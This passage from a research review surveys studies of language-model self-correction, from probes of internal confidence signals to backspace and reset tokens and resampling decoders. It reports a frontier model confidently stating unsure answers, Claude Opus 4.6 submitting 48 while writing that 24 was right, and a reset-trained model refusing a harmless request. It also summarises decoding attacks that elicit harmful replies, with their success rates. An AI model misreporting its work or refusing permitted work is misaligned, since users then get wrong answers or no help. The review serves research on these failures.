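The study also included no model above 15 billion parameters and none trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Its figures may not apply to frontier models, which often check their work without being told to. But Anthropic still found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

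### The same error in someone else's text

Some evidence suggests that writing an error makes a model less likely to point it out. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors either as the model's own or as coming from someone else. When the error was attributed to someone else, models used 179.5% more correction markers (words such as "Wait" and "But") on grade-school mathematics and 73.6% more on a harder set of problems.

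*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding "Wait" after a model's own error reduced missed errors by 89.3%. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted. Theron's results suggest caution about using "Wait" as a general remedy, since doubt can also make a model abandon correct work.

According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models, particularly larger ones, are better at locating their errors afterwards if they wrote their reasoning as separate steps. Theron's models also wrote in numbered steps but still did not report errors as they made them.

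A model can also repair an error without remarking on it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions from Gemma-2-9B, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On grade-school problems, 94.5% of continuations returned to the right answer without mentioning the error, 1.6% explicitly corrected the step and 3.9% ended in a wrong answer. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, 40.9% ended in a wrong answer.

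Silent repair is hard to distinguish from spoken repair. Jia and Mu used a Claude model to sort the continuations, and changing its instructions moved the silent share of the successful ones from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators found fewer spoken corrections than Claude had under the original instructions, which supports the view that most repairs were silent. The success rate on grade-school problems was high partly because the experiment used only problems the tested model had already solved. In Theron's test, by contrast, the models had made the errors themselves, on problems they often got wrong.

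### A direction for being on course

A model may register an error internally without mentioning it in its output. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in Qwen3-8B for an internal estimate of whether the current approach will succeed, which they call value.

The researchers started with 300 conversations, written by Claude Opus 4.6, about a guessing game. The player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The researchers took the first paragraph the player wrote after working out the rule. They averaged the network's activations over the tokens after the point where the text satisfied the rule, and subtracted the average over the tokens before it. This difference is a direction in the activations called the value axis. The axis separated the two parts of the paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95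 on 25 rules not used to build it.

The model also solved 455 problems from the AIME, and the researchers asked it 100 times per solution whether its answer was correct. Just before the reply, activations along the same direction separated the solutions it mostly endorsed from the others with an AUROC above 0.75. Within solutions, the value fell sharply just before the model wrote a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". The model backtracked more often when steered toward low value and less often when steered toward high value. The value signal may therefore play a part when a solution recovers after "But wait".

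However, this signal tracks the model's confidence, which can be misplaced. In a test with 225 programming problems, changing variable names to single letters lowered the value more clearly than introducing bugs did, even though renaming variables shouldn't change what a program does. Jiang and colleagues also trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". This raised the value at that word, and when the models had to use it in a program, they wrote fewer explanatory comments.

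The main experiments used one small model, and none of them isolated a single improbable token, so it is unknown whether sampling such a token lowers the value immediately or only once it has caused trouble.

### Activations that predict which errors a model can correct

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) looked for a judgement that a model forms right after it answers. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answered 7,227 trivia questions with greedy decoding, so even its wrong answers consisted of the tokens it ranked most probable. The researchers then showed the model its answer, asked whether it was correct and had it answer again. Gemma judged 98% of its correct answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

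The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations at the line break after the answer. At that point the network has processed the answer but not the request to check it.

| What the probe predicted | Probe | Best prediction from stated confidence and token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma would reject the answer | 0.958 | 0.715 |
| Whether Gemma's changed answer would be right | 0.614 | 0.475 |
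| Whether Qwen2.5-7B's second answer would be right | 0.774 | 0.568 |

The probability of the answer's tokens was no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.481. The activations at the line break must therefore contain an assessment of the answer that goes beyond how likely its tokens were. The evidence that these activations show which errors the model can correct is weaker. The probe's AUROC was 0.614, so it ranks a correctable error above an uncorrectable one only about 61% of the time.

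To test whether Gemma uses the activations at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which left the model almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original line-break activations in one middle layer brought back about 74% of this ability. Removing them from an otherwise normal run made no difference, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

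Qwen2.5-7B was also one of Theron's four models. It could detect some of its wrong trivia answers when asked directly, but its running percentages in mathematics were nearly useless. So a general inability to judge its own output can't be the whole explanation. But the two tests differ in several ways. A wrong name may be easier to recognise than a wrong step in a calculation, and Kumaran and colleagues asked about a finished answer.

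### Answer thrashing

Sometimes a model remarks on its error repeatedly but keeps making it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes this behavior, called answer thrashing, in transcripts from the model's training. In one, the model calculated the area of a triangle as 24 cm² but kept giving 48 as the answer. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", insisted several times that the answer was 24, and then submitted 48.

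Training had rewarded 48 because the answer key was wrong. Anthropic traced the model's answer to a feature (an activation pattern that researchers can link to a concept or behavior) that makes the model write "48". This feature was already active while the model was reading the problem, so the wrong number was a learned response rather than a chance result of sampling.

Thrashing can have causes other than a wrong answer key. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reports thrashing on variable names in code and suggests that memorised sequences in general can produce it. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts and is about 70% less frequent in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, and doesn't expect it to happen often in ordinary use. The model usually recovers, but occasionally it submits an empty answer.

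Across 40 examples from Mythos Preview, activations associated with words such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal once the model recovered. In these transcripts, the model detects and reports the error but repeatedly fails to correct it.

### Interrupting an off-topic answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used steering to provoke errors. They gave five open models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, and strengthened a feature unrelated to the request at every token of the reply. They set the strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the replies and counted a new attempt only where the steered model explicitly started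 over.

In one case, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B toward body positions while it explained probability. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of its steered replies and improved in about half of those (3.8% of all its steered replies). The four smaller models started over in at most 1.2% of theirs. Without steering, the researchers found no restarts in 7,892 replies. Nearly all of those replies were good, so this result shows that false alarms were rare, but it doesn't show how well the models catch ordinary errors.

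Reading off-topic text can be enough to make a model restart its reply, so a restart does not by itself show that the model detected interference with its activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies and gave them to the same model as a prefill, without steering. The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when it was steered on the same requests.

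When the researchers switched off 26 features that distinguish on-topic from off-topic replies, the restart rate fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features did not reduce successful restarts. As in Theron's experiment, prompting led to many more attempts at correction. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

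### When the error returns on a second try

An error caused by a learned response or continuous steering can happen again on a second draw, whereas one caused by chance is unlikely to recur. If the software deletes a wrong token and draws again from the same distribution, the chance of repeating the mistake is 1% for a token with a probability of 1%, but 90% if training has raised that probability to 90%.

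Whether a slip recurs is therefore evidence about its cause. Suppose that 99% of slips are chance draws, which recur 1% of the time, and the other 1% are learned responses, which recur 90% of the time. After one repetition, the probability that the slip is a learned response rises from 1% to 48%. After two, it is 99%.

This calculation assumes that the wrong token is removed before the second draw. A model that corrects itself in words leaves the token in the text, where it can make the same token more likely the next time. An unlucky draw could therefore lead to repeated errors, and some of the later 48s in the Opus 4.6 transcript may have come partly from the earlier ones.

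In the steering experiment's matched test, only about half of the model's restarts improved the answer while the steering continued. When the same kind of off-topic text was prefilled without steering, about 95% did. A token sampled by chance resembles the prefill, because nothing keeps pushing the model off course once the token is in the text. The main obstacle with prefills was that the model usually didn't restart, even after hundreds of characters on the wrong subject, which should be much easier to notice than one wrong token.

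Returning to a topic is also easier than repairing a calculation. Even when Theron told the models which step was wrong, they reached the right answer in only 13% to 43% of continuations.

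## Training a model to take back what it wrote

When a model corrects itself in words, the error stays in the text, and the model can copy it later. Since 2023, several groups have added a special token that lets a model withdraw text it has already written. The model has to produce this token itself, so it must learn from examples when to withdraw text and how to continue afterward.

The three earliest designs, from 2023 and 2024, used small models. One deletes a single token, one discards a whole reply, and one abandons an unfinished step in a calculation.

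### Deleting one token

In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) added a backspace token to Meta's open model Llama 2 7B. When the sampler draws this token, the software removes the token before it and rolls the key–value cache back by one position, so the network continues as if the removed token had never been there.

Cundy and Ermon designed SequenceMatch to stop errors from compounding, the concern behind exposure bias. They treated writing as imitation learning. The learner's situation is the text so far, and it can add a token or delete the last one. Ordinary training teaches the learner to act as the expert would in situations the expert reaches. SequenceMatch also trains it to reach those situations about as often as the expert does, which favours returning to normal text after a mistake.

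The researchers trained the model to use the backspace by inserting random tokens from the vocabulary into real text. A made-up example shows what the model learns from one insertion.

| Text so far | Correct next action |
|---|---|
| The train leaves at | add "noon" |
| The train leaves at giraffe | backspace |
| The train leaves at | add "noon" |

The software inserts "giraffe", but the correct action in the first row is still "noon". The model therefore learns to delete random words without learning to write them.

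The loss uses a quantity that ordinary training leaves free. After a text s, the network gives each action a score ℓ(a), and the softmax depends on

V(s) = ln Σ e^ℓ(a)

An action's log-probability is ℓ(a) − V(s). Adding the same amount to every score raises V but changes no probability, so V can serve as an estimate of how promising the text is. If s′ is the text after the action, the action's implied reward is

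r = ℓ(a) − γV(s′)

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later tokens less weight. Training maximises the average of r − r²/4 on real text, minus half the average of V(s) − γV(s′) on real text, minus half the same average on text the model has written. The last part brings the model's own mistakes into training. In practice, Cundy and Ermon also penalised large values of r on the model's own text and kept part of the ordinary loss.

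They first tested the method on addition and subtraction in different number bases, with only 5,000 training questions. SequenceMatch reached 85% to 90% accuracy and beat ordinary training, both with and without the same backspace examples.

The researchers also planted wrong digits at the start of four answers, and the model deleted them every time. One problem was 4354 + 33 in base 8, which equals 4407. After a planted "5", the model wrote a backspace and then "4417", making an error of its own that it didn't correct. Two of the four final answers printed in the paper are correct.

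In a second test, the model continued web text at temperature 1 without truncation, so it could sample tail tokens. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.85 with ordinary training and 0.91 with SequenceMatch. Adding the backspace under the ordinary loss gave 0.84, so the backspace examples alone did not help. Cundy and Ermon did not test the new loss without a backspace, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from deleting tokens.

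In the closest test of a single odd token, the last token of a web text was replaced with a random one. In three of the four published examples, the model immediately deleted the random token: a word fragment in one, a Japanese character in another and some Cyrillic letters in the third. ZAYA1-8B, by contrast, mostly kept writing after its stray characters. But deletion didn't guarantee a good continuation. After the Japanese character was deleted from a column about Barack Obama, the continuation described a K-pop concert.

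The model sometimes deleted its own errors too. While translating a sentence into French, it wrote "Il call", deleted "call" and continued with the French verb "rentrait".

### What a second draw can fix

Because a backspace restores the earlier text exactly, the model draws again from the same distribution. Let p be the chance of drawing a wrong token and d the chance that the model deletes it. If the model never deletes a right token and can delete as often as necessary, the chance that a wrong token remains is

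p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Chance of a wrong draw | Remaining if the model deletes 60% | Remaining if it deletes 90% | Remaining if it deletes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| 90% | 78% | 47% | 0% |

Resampling therefore corrects most improbable wrong tokens, even when the model misses many errors. But a wrong token to which the model assigns high probability tends to be sampled again after each deletion, until the model fails to delete it.

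### Discarding a whole reply

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to abandon harmful replies. The model writes a reset token and starts again. The user sees only what comes after the reset, but the discarded text stays in the model's context, so the second attempt comes from a different distribution, one that can depend on what went wrong in the first.

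In one example, a user asked for a manifesto urging union workers to commit violence. A model without the reset token wrote the manifesto. A model with the token wrote "Sure," followed by the reset token, and then asked the user to explain the request in a non-violent way.

The researchers started from the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and trained them in two stages. For each harmful request they had one safe reply and one unsafe reply. A safety classifier checked random beginnings of the unsafe reply until it found one that was already unsafe. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, used the loss

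−ln p(reset token, then safe reply | request, unsafe beginning) − ln p(safe reply | request)

The unsafe beginning appears only after the bar, as context, so the model learns to respond to it but not to write it.

The second stage was direct preference optimization, this time applied to whole replies. It used two kinds of pairs.

| Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|
| Unsafe beginning, reset token, safe reply | The full unsafe reply |
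| The full safe reply | Safe beginning, reset token, unsafe reply |

Only 1,367 of the pairs concerned safety. Another 12,260 came from ordinary conversations and served to keep the model helpful.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on 1,033 harmful requests with greedy decoding.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, both stages without resets | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Unsafe replies, first stage with resets | 9.0% | 4.8% |
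| Unsafe replies, both stages with resets | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Replies with a reset after the first stage | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Replies with a reset after both stages | 60.6% | 49.9% |

After training only on examples of resetting, the models rarely used the reset token. They used it more often after the second stage, which trained them to prefer resetting to finishing an unsafe reply.

After that, the models reset too often. In one case, Llama refused to write a tutorial on fake news, then reset and refused again. The preference pairs may explain this, because they penalise a needless reset only when an unsafe reply follows it. Zhang and colleagues considered adding pairs that would also discourage switching from one safe reply to another, but did not try them.

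Lowering the reset token's score before the softmax makes resets rarer. When the researchers lowered it by 20, which divides the token's odds by nearly 500 million, Llama's unsafe rate only doubled, to about 3%. This suggests that most of its resets were not preventing a harmful reply.

On the harmful requests, resets delayed the first visible token by about a second on average and cut the rate of useful output by about 12%. Lowering the score by 5 removed most of this slowdown and kept a similar level of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

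### Many samples of the same request

A reset token is best suited to a problem that greedy decoding hides. A model may refuse a request when it always takes the most probable token but comply after an unlucky draw. Zhang and colleagues therefore also sampled replies at temperature 1, up to ten per request. The last column below shows the result expected from ten samples if every request carried the same risk on every draw.

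| Model | Unsafe, greedy | Unsafe, one sample | At least one unsafe in ten | Expected with equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma without resets | 10.8% | 25.2% | over 80% | 95% |
| Gemma with resets | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% | 55% |
| Llama without resets | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% | 79% |
| Llama with resets | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% | 25% |

Resets removed most of the increase in unsafe replies that came from random sampling. Without them, moving from greedy decoding to one random sample raised the unsafe rate by 14.4 points for Gemma and 9.2 for Llama. With them, the increases were 1.5 and 1.3 points. A single reply from a model with resets was also safer than the reply a classifier picked as the safer of two from a model without them.

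Repeated sampling still weakens the protection that resets provide. After ten samples, Llama with resets had produced a harmful reply to 16% of requests, slightly more than Llama without resets produced in a single sample. The measured figures are all lower than they would be if every request carried the same risk, so the risk is concentrated in certain requests, where the reset fails repeatedly or the model often complies.

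These bad draws probably involved few very improbable tokens. If a model gives a harmful reply once in ten samples, that reply can start with an opening with a probability of 10%, such as "Sure". Zhang and colleagues did not report token probabilities, so the tests show recovery from unlucky replies but not from tokens of any particular surprisal.

### Signs of an error inside a small model

Harmful replies are fairly easy to recognise and replace with a refusal, but wrong steps in a calculation are harder to recognise and correct. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied such steps in small models they trained from scratch on artificial school problems.

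A program generated the problems, each a chain of quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio of a school. All sums wrap around at 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The hard part is finding an order in which to compute the quantities. The most common mistake was starting to define a quantity before its inputs were known.

Ye and colleagues trained a probe to determine from the network's activations whether a quantity was ready to compute. They applied it just after the model had named the quantity and before it gave a value. The probe was right 99% of the time over all quantities, and it detected about 60% of the cases in which the model had named a quantity too early. Ye and colleagues call this pattern "regret", though the finding shows only that the activations often contain evidence of the error once the name is in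 the text. The models were trained only on correct solutions.

They attribute the timing to a change in what the network computes. Before naming a quantity, the model has to consider many candidates and may wrongly treat one as ready to compute. Once the name is written, attention can focus on that quantity's inputs and detect a missing one.

Whenever the probe signalled an error, the researchers then had software delete the sentence and sample another, up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%.

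Missed errors can't fully explain this. If the probe had caught 60% of the errors and redrawing had fixed all of those, accuracy would have reached about 91%. More likely, many errors were the model's most probable choice. In the bottom row of the redraw table, where a wrong choice has a probability of 90%, catching 60% of errors still leaves 78% of the final choices wrong. A perfect detector leaves none wrong, and Ye and colleagues did get a much larger gain when they replaced the probe with one.

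An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation. It found that many of these mistakes were systematic, because the model wrongly represented a quantity as ready or necessary, and that probes could predict some of them before the model wrote its first step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that seemingly harmless errors in a learned checker can cause standard decoding methods to fail badly.

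### Training on corrected errors

Ye and colleagues got much better results by adding errors and their corrections to the training text, and they call the result retry data. Before each step, the program has a fixed probability of inserting a wrong quantity followed by a special "back" token. It then continues with a correct step. Here is the start of one solution, shortened.

| Step in the training text | Reason |
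|---|---|
| Daypacks per dance studio: p = 17 | The problem gives this number. |
| Daypacks per film studio: back | Two of its inputs are still unknown. |
| Messenger bags per film studio: W = 13 | The problem gives this number. |
| Film studios at Central High: B = p + W = 7 | Both inputs are now known. |

The abandoned name stays in the text. The model trains on this data with the ordinary loss, the sum of −ln p over all tokens, including the wrong names. A second version left the wrong names out of the loss, but the benefit was small. With an insertion probability of 50%, this raised average accuracy across all the tests from 97.5% to 97.7%.

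The next table compares the methods on one set of 23-operation problems. The models given retry data were pretrained on as many tokens as the original model, but on fewer problems, because retries make each solution longer.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on correct solutions only | 78% |
| The same model, redrawing when the probe signals an error | 80% |
| Pretraining on retry data, 20% insertions | 92% |
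| Pretraining on retry data, 50% insertions | 94% |

Models trained on data with 20% insertions made few mistakes themselves, using the back token less than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on hard problems. At each point a correct step was still the most likely continuation, and the wrong names split the remaining probability, so a low temperature avoids most of them. But under ordinary sampling at temperature 1, a model that had learned the data perfectly, including the wrong names, would insert an error before a step as often as the training text did.

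Fine-tuning a pretrained model on retry data was much less successful. Ye and colleagues tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With 20% insertions, accuracy on the same problems ranged from 63% to 79%, and some versions made the model worse. Training all the weights on retry data, in the same amount as the original pretraining data, raised accuracy to 88%. They concluded that the model almost has the skill to detect errors already, but correcting them requires extensive changes.

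That conclusion applies to correcting reasoning, but not to every kind of retraction. Cundy and Ermon used LoRA-style training to teach Llama 2 to use a backspace. Zhang and colleagues needed few safety examples, perhaps because a refusal is much easier to write than the correct next step in a calculation.

Real mathematics texts rarely contain labelled mistakes, so Ye and colleagues also tried artificial mistakes that were easy to generate. They inserted the name of a quantity earlier than it appears in the correct solution, followed by the back token. Some of these insertions were not errors, since the model could already have computed the quantity. Accuracy was 91% with 20% insertions but fell to 61% with 50%.

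### Newer methods

Reinforcement learning has since taught large reasoning models to retract steps using ordinary words such as "wait", without a special token. Research on special tokens has continued.

In *Step Back to Leap Forward* (February 2025), Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained small Llama models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. Their data contained three kinds of wrong step, each followed by a backtrack token: dead ends, false sums and numbers that were not in the puzzle. The loss covered the correct beginning and the backtrack token but not the wrong step.

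The model samples N possible continuations. The software takes some of those that contain a backtrack token, goes back one step in each, and tries again from there. It then picks the candidate that the model gives the highest average probability per token.

| Method, Llama 3.2 1B | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Trained on correct solutions, greedy | 28.6% |
| Trained with backtracking data, greedy | 28.9% |
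| 32 samples, no return to an earlier step | 70.7% |
| 32 samples, one round of returns | 73.5% |

Training with the token made almost no difference to greedy decoding. Most of the improvement came from drawing many samples and setting aside those with a backtrack token, so the token worked mainly as a quality check. Backtracking itself added only about 3 points. A conventional method that used a separate reward model to choose among eight samples solved 41.3% of the problems. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one, at 64.1%. Yang and colleagues tested no other kind of task.

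A reset can discard pages of good text because of one offensive sentence. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, March 2025) instead trains a model to replace only the offending passage. The model writes a backtrack token, repeats the passage, writes a replace token and then gives a safe version. In a test on 100 replies where the researchers had prefilled the start of a toxic passage, the share with unsafe continuations fell from 58% to 6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 66% to 7% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All the bad text in these tests came from prefills, so the results don't show how well the models edited their own mistakes.

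The training also had a hidden drawback. Some of the same researchers later compared a model trained on BSAFE's data with an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and a judge preferred the ordinary model's answers in 71.8% of cases.

That comparison comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, February 2026). In this version, the model names the type of violation, then writes a token meaning "backtrack by X", where X is a number of tokens. The software removes that many tokens from what the user sees, but they stay in the model's context. For the first stage of training, the researchers inserted harmful passages into the model's own good answers. Because they had the original answers, they knew exactly where the model should return to and how it should continue. This method almost eliminated the loss in answer quality, and the newly trained model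 was preferred in 49.4% of judgements.

In the second stage, the model wrote its own replies, and another language model, the critic, checked them for violations. Each reply received one of these rewards.

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation and no retraction | +1 |
| A violation left in place | −1 |
| A violation retracted, with a safe and useful result | +1 |
| A violation retracted, with a poor result | −0.2 |
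| Harmless text retracted | −0.5 |

Unlike the reset training, this scheme directly penalises needless retractions. The rewards determine how sure a model should be before it retracts. If q is the chance that a passage is a violation and the correction always succeeds, the average reward is q − 0.5(1 − q) for retracting and (1 − q) − q for leaving the passage. Retracting has the higher average reward when q is above 43%. If half of the corrections succeed, the threshold rises to 52%.

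On a set of harmful requests from real chatbot conversations, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with ordinary instruction tuning gave harmful replies 24% to 28% of the time. The first stage alone reduced this to between 14% and 17%, and the full method cut it to 1% or 2%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

When Sel and colleagues also blocked the retraction tokens in a fully trained model, the rate rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the instruction-tuned model's 24%. So the training mostly taught the model to retract harmful text, and did much less to teach it to avoid writing such text. The rewards allow this because a harmful passage followed by a good correction earns as much as a reply that was safe throughout.

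After this training, changing the decoding parameters rarely provoked harmful replies. The success rate of such attempts fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on one set of requests and from 54.9% to 3.7% on another.

### What sets off a retraction

Of these methods, SequenceMatch responds most directly to improbable tokens, because it trains the model on random errors. But the model did not delete every random token. In one of the four test passages, a news report on an election, the random token "operations" followed "A recount is not automatic,". The model kept it and continued with "manager Michael McLaughlin said". The resulting sentence made sense, but it falsely attributed the statement to a source the model had invented.

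The odds formula for inserted words also applies to this training data and explains why a model might keep an improbable token. Suppose the software inserts a random token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 at 1% of positions. A token with a probability of 1 in 100 million then has a 97% chance of being an insertion, but one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has only a 0.03% chance. A model that learned this pattern exactly would delete stray characters and keep nearly everything else. SequenceMatch's own loss may shift the threshold, because it also penalises text that departs from the data.

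In Cundy and Ermon's arithmetic test, training on randomly inserted digits improved accuracy more than training on random tokens from the whole vocabulary, which are less realistic errors. Base 8 has only eight digits, so with the same share of insertions, a digit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 56% chance of being an insertion. Even so, a digit is more likely than not to be an insertion only when its probability is far below that of a typical harmful draw in Ko and colleagues' solutions.

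Training for the reset and the later safety methods marks text as bad if a classifier or critic finds it harmful, whatever its probability. "Sure," may well be the most likely opening to a reply, but it was followed by a reset because of the request it answered. A Tibetan character in a recipe breaks no safety rule, and under the 2026 reward scheme the model would lose half a point for retracting it. None of the safety studies tested whether a model removes a harmless odd token, but nothing in their training would teach it to.

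Ye and colleagues' models respond to a logical error, naming a quantity before its inputs are known. The steps already written contain the evidence of the error, whether sampling drew an unlikely name or the most probable one. This kind of check can therefore catch a plausible wrong token that a probability test would miss. However, it covers only the type of error in the training data, and the artificial problems had just one common type.

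## Decoding methods that return to earlier tokens

A backspace or reset token works only if the model produces it at the right moment. Decoding software can instead return to earlier tokens by a fixed rule, whether or not the model produces such a token. Some methods resample a single token, and others delete everything after some point and have the model generate it again.

Returning to an earlier token is worthwhile only if new evidence has appeared since it was drawn. If the software deletes every token whose surprisal exceeds some limit and redraws until one passes, the text has exactly the same distribution as if truncation had removed those tokens before sampling. A filter such as min-p therefore does the same job without the wasted draws. More useful methods rely on later evidence, such as the next token, the entropy of later predictions or the result from a separate checker.

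### Redrawing a token in light of the next one

Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025) introduced Resample-Previous-Tokens (RPT) in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*. With a window of two tokens, RPT redraws a token after the model has written the next one.

1. Draw two tokens, a and b, in the ordinary way.
2. Draw a again, this time from its probabilities given the earlier text and b.
3. Draw b again, given the earlier text and the new a.
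4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then move on.

Step 2 is usually easier than an ordinary prediction because b carries information about a:

p(a | text, b) = p(a | text) × p(b | text, a) / p(b | text)

In a made-up example, a story has reached "Anna opened the". Only two tokens can follow, "door" with a probability of 99.9% and "dog" with 0.1%. The sampler draws "dog". The table shows two tokens the sampler might draw next.

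| Next token | Probability after "door" | Probability after "dog" | Chance that "dog" survives step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 20% | 5% | 0.03% |
| "food" | 0.0001% | 10% | 99% |

If the next token is "and", the software almost certainly replaces "dog" with "door". If it is "food", "dog" almost certainly stays, because "dog food" makes sense and "door food" does not. Keeping "dog" is fine in a story, but a wrong digit in a calculation could also stay if the next token fits it.

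If the model's probabilities were exact, this procedure would not make odd tokens rarer. It would change "dog" to "door" as often as "door" to "dog", so the distribution of pairs would stay the same. RPT can therefore help only where the model's ordinary predictions are wrong, for instance because they give unlikely tokens too much probability, and predictions that use the next token are more accurate.

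In their main tests, however, Gat and colleagues took the most probable token in step 2 instead of drawing at random, and accepted it only if its probability was above 90%. Under that rule, the software readily turns "dog" into "door" but almost never does the reverse.

### Training on swapped neighbours

A model that reads from left to right has no direct way to predict a token from the one after it. Gat and colleagues trained a model to do this by swapping neighbouring tokens in the training text. For example, swapping "door" and "and" turns "Anna opened the door and left" into "Anna opened the and door left", and the model learns the following predictions.

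| Token just read | Token to predict | Position of the target relative to the token just read |
|---|---|---|
| the | door | 1 ahead |
| and | door | 1 back |
| door | left | 2 ahead |

The network takes the distance to the target as an extra input. Half of the training sequences contained swaps, about 80 in every 4,096 tokens, so most of the training was still ordinary prediction.

Gat and colleagues trained a baseline model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They then trained the version saved after 900 billion tokens on the remaining 100 billion with swaps, so both models saw the same text. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on five of the nine tests and the average over all nine.

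| Test | Baseline | Swap training, ordinary sampling | Swap training, one round of RPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions (HumanEval+) | 25.6 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Short Python tasks (MBPP) | 39.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 35.2 | 35.5 | 37.5 |
| Java | 37.9 | 38.3 | 41.1 |
| PHP | 28.5 | 26.1 | 25.5 |
| Average of all nine | 28.3 | 29.8 | 30.4 |

Gat and colleagues report a relative gain of roughly 10%, but the nine-test average rose by about 7%. Swap training alone raised it by 5%, and resampling added another 2%. A second round of resampling brought the average down to 29.5%. When the researchers drew at random in step 2 and dropped the 90% rule, one round gave an average of 29.4%, slightly worse than no resampling.

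These tests also sampled very few improbable tokens. The researchers reported the best result from temperatures of 0, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.1, if one token has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, sampling picks the less likely one about three times in ten billion draws. Gat and colleagues report that RPT is particularly effective at higher temperatures, where it should matter more for improbable tokens.

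### When resampling should reduce error

Gat and colleagues also derived a condition under which RPT has a lower limit on its error than ordinary sampling. Let e₁ be the error in predicting the first token of a pair in the ordinary way, e₂ the error in predicting the second from the first, and e₀ the error in predicting the first from the second. The condition is

κ × (e₀ + e₂) / (e₁ + e₂) < 1

The factor κ depends on the true distribution of pairs. As the researchers define it, κ is at least 1, and it grows when repeated resampling moves away from the starting pair slowly. If e₁ and e₂ are equal and e₀ is half as large, the fraction is 0.75, so κ must be below 1.33. Pairs such as "dog food" make this bound hard to meet, because each token nearly determines the other and resampling keeps returning the same pair.

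The evidence that e₀ is smaller than e₁ is indirect. The model's average surprisal was much lower when it predicted a token from the context on both sides, but average surprisal is the true entropy plus the model's error, and knowing the next token lowers the true entropy too. Gat and colleagues assumed that the true entropy is close to zero, which is doubtful for ordinary text, where several words often fit.

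A direct test on real text was more encouraging. On web pages, the average probability the model gave to the actual token rose from 0.66 to 0.70 after one round, and on code it rose from 0.82 to 0.85. Further rounds changed little. On the web text, the probability of the actual token rose in 64.5% of cases.

The researchers say RPT takes more computation than ordinary sampling but give no measurement. One round on a pair requires two predictions in addition to the two that produced the pair, so RPT roughly doubles the number of predictions even if the pairs don't overlap. A window of three takes even more computation and gave about the same results.

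### Cutting where entropy rises

A window of two tokens can't undo a wrong assumption once the model has built several lines of algebra on it. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead discards everything after a chosen point. It requires no training and works in five steps.

1. Find the position in the solution with the highest entropy.
2. Among that position and the five before it, find the largest rise in entropy from one token to the next.
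3. Move back up to ten more tokens to a natural break, such as a period or a new line.
4. Delete the rest and let the model write a new continuation.
5. Accept the new continuation or restore the old one.

Asvin G. and Lindsey's results on surprise suggest one reason why step 3 might help. A surprising token raises the entropy of the next prediction, so cutting exactly where the entropy rises would leave that token in the text. Moving back to the previous break would usually remove it. Ding and colleagues give a different reason, that the cut should not fall in the middle of an expression.

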